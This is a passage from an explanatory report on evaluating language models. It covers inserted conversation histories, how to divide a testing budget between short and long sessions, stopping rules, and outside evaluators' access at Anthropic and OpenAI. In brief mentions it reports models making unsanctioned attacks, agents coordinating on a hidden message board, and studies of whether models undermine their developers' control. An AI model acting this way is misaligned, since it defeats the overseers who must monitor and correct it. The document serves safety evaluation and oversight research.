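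The model could also depart from the inserted text without recognizing that it was inserted. When the researchers inserted a whole earlier reply, Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference in 28% of cases while still accepting the reply as its own. If models do the same with an inserted history of bad decisions, a short test will underestimate how firmly they would stick to bad decisions they had made themselves.

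Wang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 fabricated histories of seriously harmful conduct, and it disowned the earlier replies 88% of the time when asked. They had no genuine histories of this kind for comparison, so the model may have been rejecting the conduct rather than recognizing that the replies weren't its own. When they only asked models to continue ordinary conversations, the models almost never mentioned that a reply had been replaced.

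Some of the clues are easy to remove. In one experiment, the testing software added hidden formatting tags to the replies, and removing them changed how often models disowned the text. Differences in writing style also exposed inserted text, which is a good reason to use histories that the tested model wrote itself.

### Checking a short test against full runs

Engineers check an acceleration factor by running some parts under normal conditions. Testers can check a short test of a language model in a similar way, by running the same model at full length from an empty history, with the same tools and tasks, and seeing whether the short test predicted the result. If they save some of those runs partway through, they can find the source of any disagreement.

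| Comparison, using the same model | What a clear difference would suggest |
|---|---|
| Full runs, and restarts from points saved in them | The restart doesn't reproduce the original environment |
| Restarts from the model's own histories, and from prepared histories of the same length | The prepared histories are unrealistic, or the model reacts to them as foreign |
| Failure rate in full runs, and the rate calculated from the short test | The estimate of how often the model reaches the dangerous histories is wrong, if the other comparisons agree |

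A few full runs can expose only large errors in a short test's predictions. Suppose the short test predicts that 20% of full runs will fail, and four out of 20 do. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate still runs from about 6% to 44%, so the prediction could be wrong by a factor of two or three. If none of the 20 fail, the upper limit is 14%, and the prediction is probably too high.

A successful check also applies only to the model the team tested. A new model may reach the dangerous histories more or less often, just as a part with a different activation energy needs a different acceleration factor.

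If a team only needs to know which of two models is safer, a short test can get the failure rates wrong as long as it ranks the models correctly. For Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, even the ranking is uncertain. OpenAI reports that Astra was less likely than Sol overall to break security and safety restrictions in its own alignment tests, while the institute found more unsanctioned attacks by Astra. Both results may be correct, since the tests cover different situations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Full-length runs of both models on the same hacking tasks, in a sealed environment, would show whether the institute's ranking holds for the long work that its simulations are meant to represent.

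## Dividing a testing budget between short and long work

A short test that starts close to a known failure saves most of the cost of a long run, but it does little to help find unknown failures. If the shop can pay for 600 turns of testing, it still has to choose between, say, sixty short conversations and ten long ones. The best choice depends on how the hazard (the chance of a first failure) changes from turn to turn.

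### The hazard rule

Suppose the shop can afford *T* turns and divides them into independent sessions of *L* turns, which makes *T*/*L* sessions. Let *h*(*t*) be the hazard of a particular failure at turn *t*. A session gets past turn *t* without the failure with chance 1 − *h*(*t*), which is close to e^(−*h*(*t*)) when the hazard is small. Multiplying these chances over the whole session gives e^(−*H*(*L*)), where *H*(*L*) is the sum of the hazards from turn 1 to turn *L*. The chance that at least one session shows the failure is therefore

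chance of detection ≈ 1 − exp(−(*T*/*L*) × *H*(*L*))

Since *T* is fixed, the shop can only improve its chances by raising *H*(*L*)/*L*, the average hazard per turn. Short sessions have the highest average if the hazard falls as a conversation goes on, and long sessions do if it rises. If the hazard is constant, *H*(*L*) is *h* × *L*, so the average is *h* at every length and the shop can use whatever length is convenient.

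Starting a session also costs something, because someone has to reset the order database and invent a customer. If this work costs as much as *s* turns, the shop can afford only *T*/(*L* + *s*) sessions:

chance of detection ≈ 1 − exp(−*T* × *H*(*L*)/(*L* + *s*))

If a failure has a constant hazard of 0.005 per turn and sessions need no set-up, 600 turns have a 95% chance of finding it at any session length. If each session uses ten turns of that budget for set-up, ten-turn sessions lose half the budget to it, and the chance drops to 78%. Sixty-turn sessions lose only a seventh, and the chance is 92%.

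The same formula shows when to end a session. Continuing is worthwhile as long as the next turn's hazard is higher than *H*(*L*)/(*L* + *s*), the average return so far with set-up included. A larger set-up *s* lowers this average, so it usually makes longer sessions worthwhile.

Computing costs can have the opposite effect, because long conversations take more processing per turn. Ten sessions of 60 turns process about 5.5 times as much text as 60 sessions of 10 turns. This matters little to the shop if most of its budget pays for people's time, but it could matter a lot in an automated audit.

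### An example with 600 turns

Suppose the shop's assistant can fail in two ways. The early failure, giving a wrong return deadline, has a hazard of 0.02 in each of the first five turns and zero afterwards. The late failure, forgetting the rule on opened goods, has a hazard of zero through turn 30 and 0.005 per turn after that.

Every session of at least five turns adds 0.1 to the exponent for the early failure (five turns at 0.02 per turn). A 60-turn session also adds 0.15 to the exponent for the late failure (30 turns at 0.005 per turn), but a ten-turn session adds nothing to that exponent.

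| How the shop divides 600 turns | Chance of finding the early failure | Chance of finding the late failure |
|---|---|---|
| Sixty sessions of 10 turns | 99.8% | 0% |
| Ten sessions of 60 turns | 63% | 78% |
| Thirty sessions of 10 turns and five of 60 | 97% | 53% |

Moving half the turns from short sessions to long ones lowers the chance of finding the early failure by less than three percentage points and raises the chance of finding the late one by 53. The loss is small because, well before the sixtieth short session, each additional one was adding little.

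Each long session takes 30 turns to reach the point where the late failure can occur. If the shop could supply those turns as a prepared history, all 600 turns could expose the failure, and the chance of finding it would rise to 95%. This assumes the prepared history is as likely to lead to the failure as a real one, which the shop would have to check.

### Adding severity

The two failures may not be equally serious. Let *w* be the weight of each failure, and let *x* be the share of turns that goes to 60-turn sessions. The exponents are 6 − 5*x* for the early failure and 1.5*x* for the late one, so the shop wants to maximise

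*w*_early × [1 − e^(−(6 − 5*x*))] + *w*_late × [1 − e^(−1.5*x*)]

Setting the derivative to zero gives

*x* = [6 − ln(3.33 × *w*_early/*w*_late)] / 6.5

If the result is below 0 or above 1, the best choice is all short or all long sessions. The table rounds to whole sessions.

| Severity | Best division of 600 turns | Early failure found | Late failure found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early failure ten times as serious | 36 short sessions, 4 long | 98% | 45% |
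| Equally serious | 18 short sessions, 7 long | 92% | 65% |
| Late failure ten times as serious | 10 long sessions | 63% | 78% |

The shop should give up long sessions only if the early failure is roughly a hundred times as serious as the late one, but it should give up short sessions once the late failure is about five times as serious as the early one. Giving up short sessions is less drastic because a long session can also find the early failure.

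The weights should also reflect how often customers would encounter each failure. Suppose one in 100 of the shop's 1.56 million yearly conversations reaches turn 60, and the rest last between five and 30 turns. The early failure would then occur about 148,000 times a year and the late one about 2,200 times. If each occurrence does the same harm, the early failure has 68 times the weight, and the best division is 54 short sessions and a single long one. The shop should check how long its customers' conversations last before it pays for long tests.

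The best split also depends on the size of the budget. With equal weights and only 120 turns, the shop should use them all for short sessions. With 1,200 turns, it should spend about 83% on long ones, because the short sessions will already have found most of what they can. Mäntylä and Itkonen describe a similar result from their earlier work on dividing effort among people, where the best number of people depended on the size of the budget and on how the chance of finding each defect changed over time.

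### When testers learn

The formula gives every session the same chance of success, but real testers improve, so the rule also has to apply to people, with hours in place of turns. *T* is the total hours, *L* is the hours each person works, and *H*(*L*) is the sum of that person's hourly chances of finding the failure. A few people should work for a long time if the chance per hour rises as they learn the system, but more people should work for less time each if it falls because they run out of ideas.

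Several people working briefly did well in the jEdit experiment, while some jailbreaks took experts many hours. Mäntylä and Itkonen also cite usability research in which three novices together found as many problems as one specialist. More testers can make up for less skill only when a novice has some chance of noticing the problem.

Running the short sessions first also gives a tester dozens of results to learn from before choosing the long ones. The formula does not account for this benefit, because it would give the same answer in either order.

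### When sessions resemble each other

Sixty sessions that all repeat the same idea are less useful than sixty varied ones. Suppose the late failure can occur in only one of the shop's four kinds of complaint, but is four times as likely there. If testers choose one kind at random and use it for all ten long sessions, there is a 75% chance that the failure can't appear in any of them, and the overall chance of finding it is about 25%. If they choose a kind at random for each session, the chance of finding it is about 70%.

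People repeat ideas without meaning to. Mäntylä and Itkonen cite an experiment in which people were four times as likely to write a test that confirmed their hypothesis as one that could contradict it. They suggest that four testers may start from four different hypotheses, making it easier for one of them to notice an error. Biffl and Halling found that adding people mattered more in inspection teams of fewer than five, while using a mix of methods mattered more in larger ones. Their study was about reading documents, but it is a reasonable guide for testing budgets, where having someone try a different approach may be better than paying for a sixth tester.

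Automated sessions have this problem too. Using a different model to play the customers or grade the transcripts for part of the budget makes the sessions less alike.

### When nobody knows the hazards

The shop doesn't know its hazards in advance. It can estimate them from sessions it has already run, if testers record the turn at which each failure first appears:

hazard at turn *t* ≈ sessions that first fail at turn *t* / sessions that reach turn *t* without having failed

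If 36 sessions reach turn 20 without a failure and three of them fail on that turn, the estimated hazard there is 3/36, or about 8%. Sessions of different lengths can go into the same estimate, since each one counts only for the turns it reached. But if testers stop sessions that look unpromising, the remaining sessions are the ones most likely to fail, and the hazard estimates for later turns come out too high.

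Estimating late hazards takes many long sessions. Ten sessions of 60 turns include 300 turns after turn 30. If no failure occurs in those turns, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/300, or 1% per turn. That is twice the actual hazard of the late failure in the example, so ten long sessions without an incident would not be good evidence that the failure is absent.

A team that can't estimate the hazards can limit its risk by splitting its turns equally between two session lengths. Half the turns then go to the better length, whichever that is, so the chance of a miss is at most the square root of what it would be if all the turns went to that length. For the late failure, ten long sessions leave a 22% chance of a miss, and five leave 47%, which is the square root of 0.22. With an equal split among three lengths, the limit is the cube root.

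With this protection, a tester is quite a bit less likely to find the failures than one who knows the hazards. A tester who knew them could look for the early failure with sixty five-turn sessions and use the other 300 turns for one very long conversation. This would give a 99.8% chance of finding the early failure and a 74% chance of finding the late one, compared with 97% and 53% for the equal split. But a single long conversation could miss a failure that depends on the kind of complaint, so most testers would be wise to run at least a few.

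### A staged plan

These arguments support a three-part plan. The testers start with short sessions across as many subjects, kinds of customer and tools as they can. They write down every failure and every lead. A lead is something odd that isn't yet a failure, such as the assistant giving one customer an extra day to return a parcel, or the vague complaints that GPT-4o felt "slightly off".

The testers then follow up the best leads in long sessions. On the extra day, they could continue the conversation to see whether the assistant goes on to waive the rule on opened goods. They should also repeat the same opening a few times, because a reply that depended on chance may not appear again.

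Finally, they reserve part of the budget for long runs that don't start from any lead. Some failures give no early sign, so a team that only follows leads won't look for them. After OpenAI paused its long-running model, it turned the failures it had seen in internal use into new tests, which is also the right use for anything the reserved runs find.

The reserve is insurance. Suppose the shop spends 240 of its 600 turns on 24 short sessions and the other 360 on six long ones. The table compares using all six long sessions to follow up leads with reserving three. The size of the effect in each row is invented.

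| Effect of leads on the late failure's hazard | Late failure found, three sessions reserved | Late failure found, all six follow leads |
|---|---|---|
| Leads triple it | 83% | 93% |
| Leads make no difference | 59% | 59% |
| Leads point away from it | 36% | 0% |

With the reserve, the shop loses ten percentage points if the leads are good and gains 36 if they are misleading. If those are the only two possibilities, the reserve is worth having when the chance that the leads are misleading is above about one in five. In every case, the shop has a 95% chance of finding the early failure, as long as it is at least as likely to appear in the follow-ups as in other conversations.

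### When to stop

Many testing projects stop when the money or time runs out. *Crowdtesting* (2018), a study of projects that pay strangers on the internet to test software, looks for a better way to decide when to stop. It analyses 218 projects on a large Chinese platform, with 46,434 reports in all. Managers usually closed a project after a fixed number of days or testers, such as five days or 400 people, and admitted that this was largely guesswork.

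The researchers compared eight rules for stopping earlier. The simplest one, stopping after a set number of reports in a row with no new defect, worked best. At the median, it caught 91% of the defects that the whole project found, for 49% less money.

Five of the other rules used capture–recapture, a method for estimating animal populations. If testers find 20 defects in an early round and ten in the next, including eight they had already found, the estimated total is 20 × 10/8, or 25. They have found 22 so far, so about three should be left. The simplest version treats all defects as equally easy to find. When some are much easier, testers find the same ones in both rounds, so the overlap is large and the estimate is too low. Some of the five rules allow for such differences, but as a group they still did not work well on the crowdtesting data.

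A run of reports with no new defects can also be misleading. In 19 of the 218 projects (8.7%), the number of defects stayed level for a while and then rose sharply again. Some pauses happen by chance. If each report has a constant 10% chance of containing a new defect, a project with 200 reports has about a 96% chance of including 20 in a row with none, so a manager who stopped at the first such run would often stop too soon.

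When the shop first goes a long time without finding anything, it would do better to bring in a new tester or try another subject. If that finds nothing either, it can stop running short sessions, but it shouldn't stop testing altogether. It needs a separate stopping rule for each length of session, because a hundred clean six-turn sessions are no evidence about how the model behaves at turn 50.

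Testers can use the Good–Turing estimate to compare the value of one more short session with its cost. In the earlier example, the next conversation has about a 0.4% chance of showing a new kind of failure. If finding a new kind is worth $500 to the shop, one more conversation is worth about $2. If each conversation costs $1, including the time to check it, the shop should continue until the chance falls below 0.2%.

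Each lead needs a limit too, or one interesting conversation can use up the whole budget. Testers can give each lead a fixed number of turns and extend that limit only if something new has appeared by then.

The reserved long runs are usually too few for a rule based on pauses, so the team can instead decide beforehand what rate it wants to rule out. To rule out a hazard of 0.005 per turn after turn 30 with 95% confidence, the shop would need 600 clean turns after that point. This would take twenty 60-turn sessions, or 1,200 turns, which is twice its budget. It could accept a weaker claim or run fewer, longer conversations, though these would cover fewer kinds of complaint.

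Most of this advice follows from arithmetic or from reasoning about individual cases, and only a little of it comes from experiments.

| Advice | Basis | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|
| Match session length to the hazard | Derived from the formula | None as a way to divide a budget for language models |
| Use several testers for a short time each | Tested | Student experiment on one text editor, in which only the group had a deadline |
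| Vary the scenarios and methods | Derived, with some support | Document inspections, but not language models |
| Follow up leads in long sessions | Reasoning from cases | No controlled comparison |
| Reserve some long runs | Derived | Supported by OpenAI's experience, without a comparison |
| Stop after a run with nothing new | Tested | 218 crowdtesting projects, but not language models |
| Compare the next session's value with its cost | Derived from an estimate used in fuzzing | None for conversations |

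Researchers could test the whole plan fairly cheaply. They would give several teams the same model and budget, have some follow the plan while others divide their time as they like, and count the failures each team finds.

### Time and access for outside evaluators

Outside evaluators of the most advanced models can't plan this freely, because the developer decides how long they have and what they can see. In early 2026, METR had one month to assess the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, as described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The incidents that summer increased pressure for deeper access.

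In October, Anthropic began giving a six-person METR team access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and report their conclusions. In November, OpenAI announced its own programme with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

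Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give details of two of these arrangements.

| Evaluator | Time | Access | Limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | From October 2026 | Similar to an employee's | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in narrow categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months, with six people | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and some employees | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
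| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December 2026 | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected alignment tests and many old transcripts | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

If Apollo's six people work full time, they will have roughly 4,000 hours, more than 50 times as many as the Trajectory Labs campaign against Claude Fable 5.1 took. They will also study a different question, which is whether models try to undermine their developer's control during training, testing and internal use.

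Starting before release may matter more than the number of hours. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Under the hazard rule, a test of the wrong version in the wrong setting has a hazard of zero, however many hours it runs. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do this kind of work, but the argument is good. One of OpenAI's teams had noticed the agents' message board in May. An outsider with access to internal records might have noticed it too, though some of OpenAI's staff failed to see its importance.

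OpenAI's terms are narrower than the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the AI safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She says of employees, "They help you find your blind spots." OpenAI replied that such assessments have no standards yet, that it expects to deepen them, and that evaluators can ask to speak to employees outside the approved list.

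Von Arx's objection is consistent with the staged plan, in which evaluators use leads to decide where to do the long work. Talking to an engineer who has seen something odd may be the easiest way to get a lead. Evaluators who can't do that have to find leads by testing.

METR's work at OpenAI shows that a narrow scope can still leave room to explore. According to the announcement that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's tests may have missed. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding some of its actions.) METR can set its own priorities within that run and change them as it learns, but it would need a new agreement to follow a lead into a different run.

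### What more access changed in METR's reviews

METR published three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in 2026, each with a different level of access. In May, METR (2026) used the report and some private material to review Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed based on the report alone, but later evidence from outside the report, including METR's own tests of the model, persuaded it.

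The October review covered a different danger, harm from models that act against their developer's wishes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report, before METR had employee-like access. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models had limited abilities, rather than because of the safeguards or training. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

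A few private examples changed the reviewers' view of the monitoring, which is the clearest sign of what access can add. More time talking to the model could hardly have had the same effect, since the weakness was in how the company monitored its models. This supports reading internal documents, but does not yet support placing evaluators inside a company.

METR had much more private data for its November review. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The three reviews cover different models and dangers, so nobody can attribute their differences to access alone. In all three, METR accepted the main conclusion, and its disagreements were about the evidence and the margin of safety.

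More access also made the published evidence harder for readers to check. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review but removed nothing from it. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) alongside the November review. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from this assessment, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the important redactions. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator with the same access might have reached a different view.
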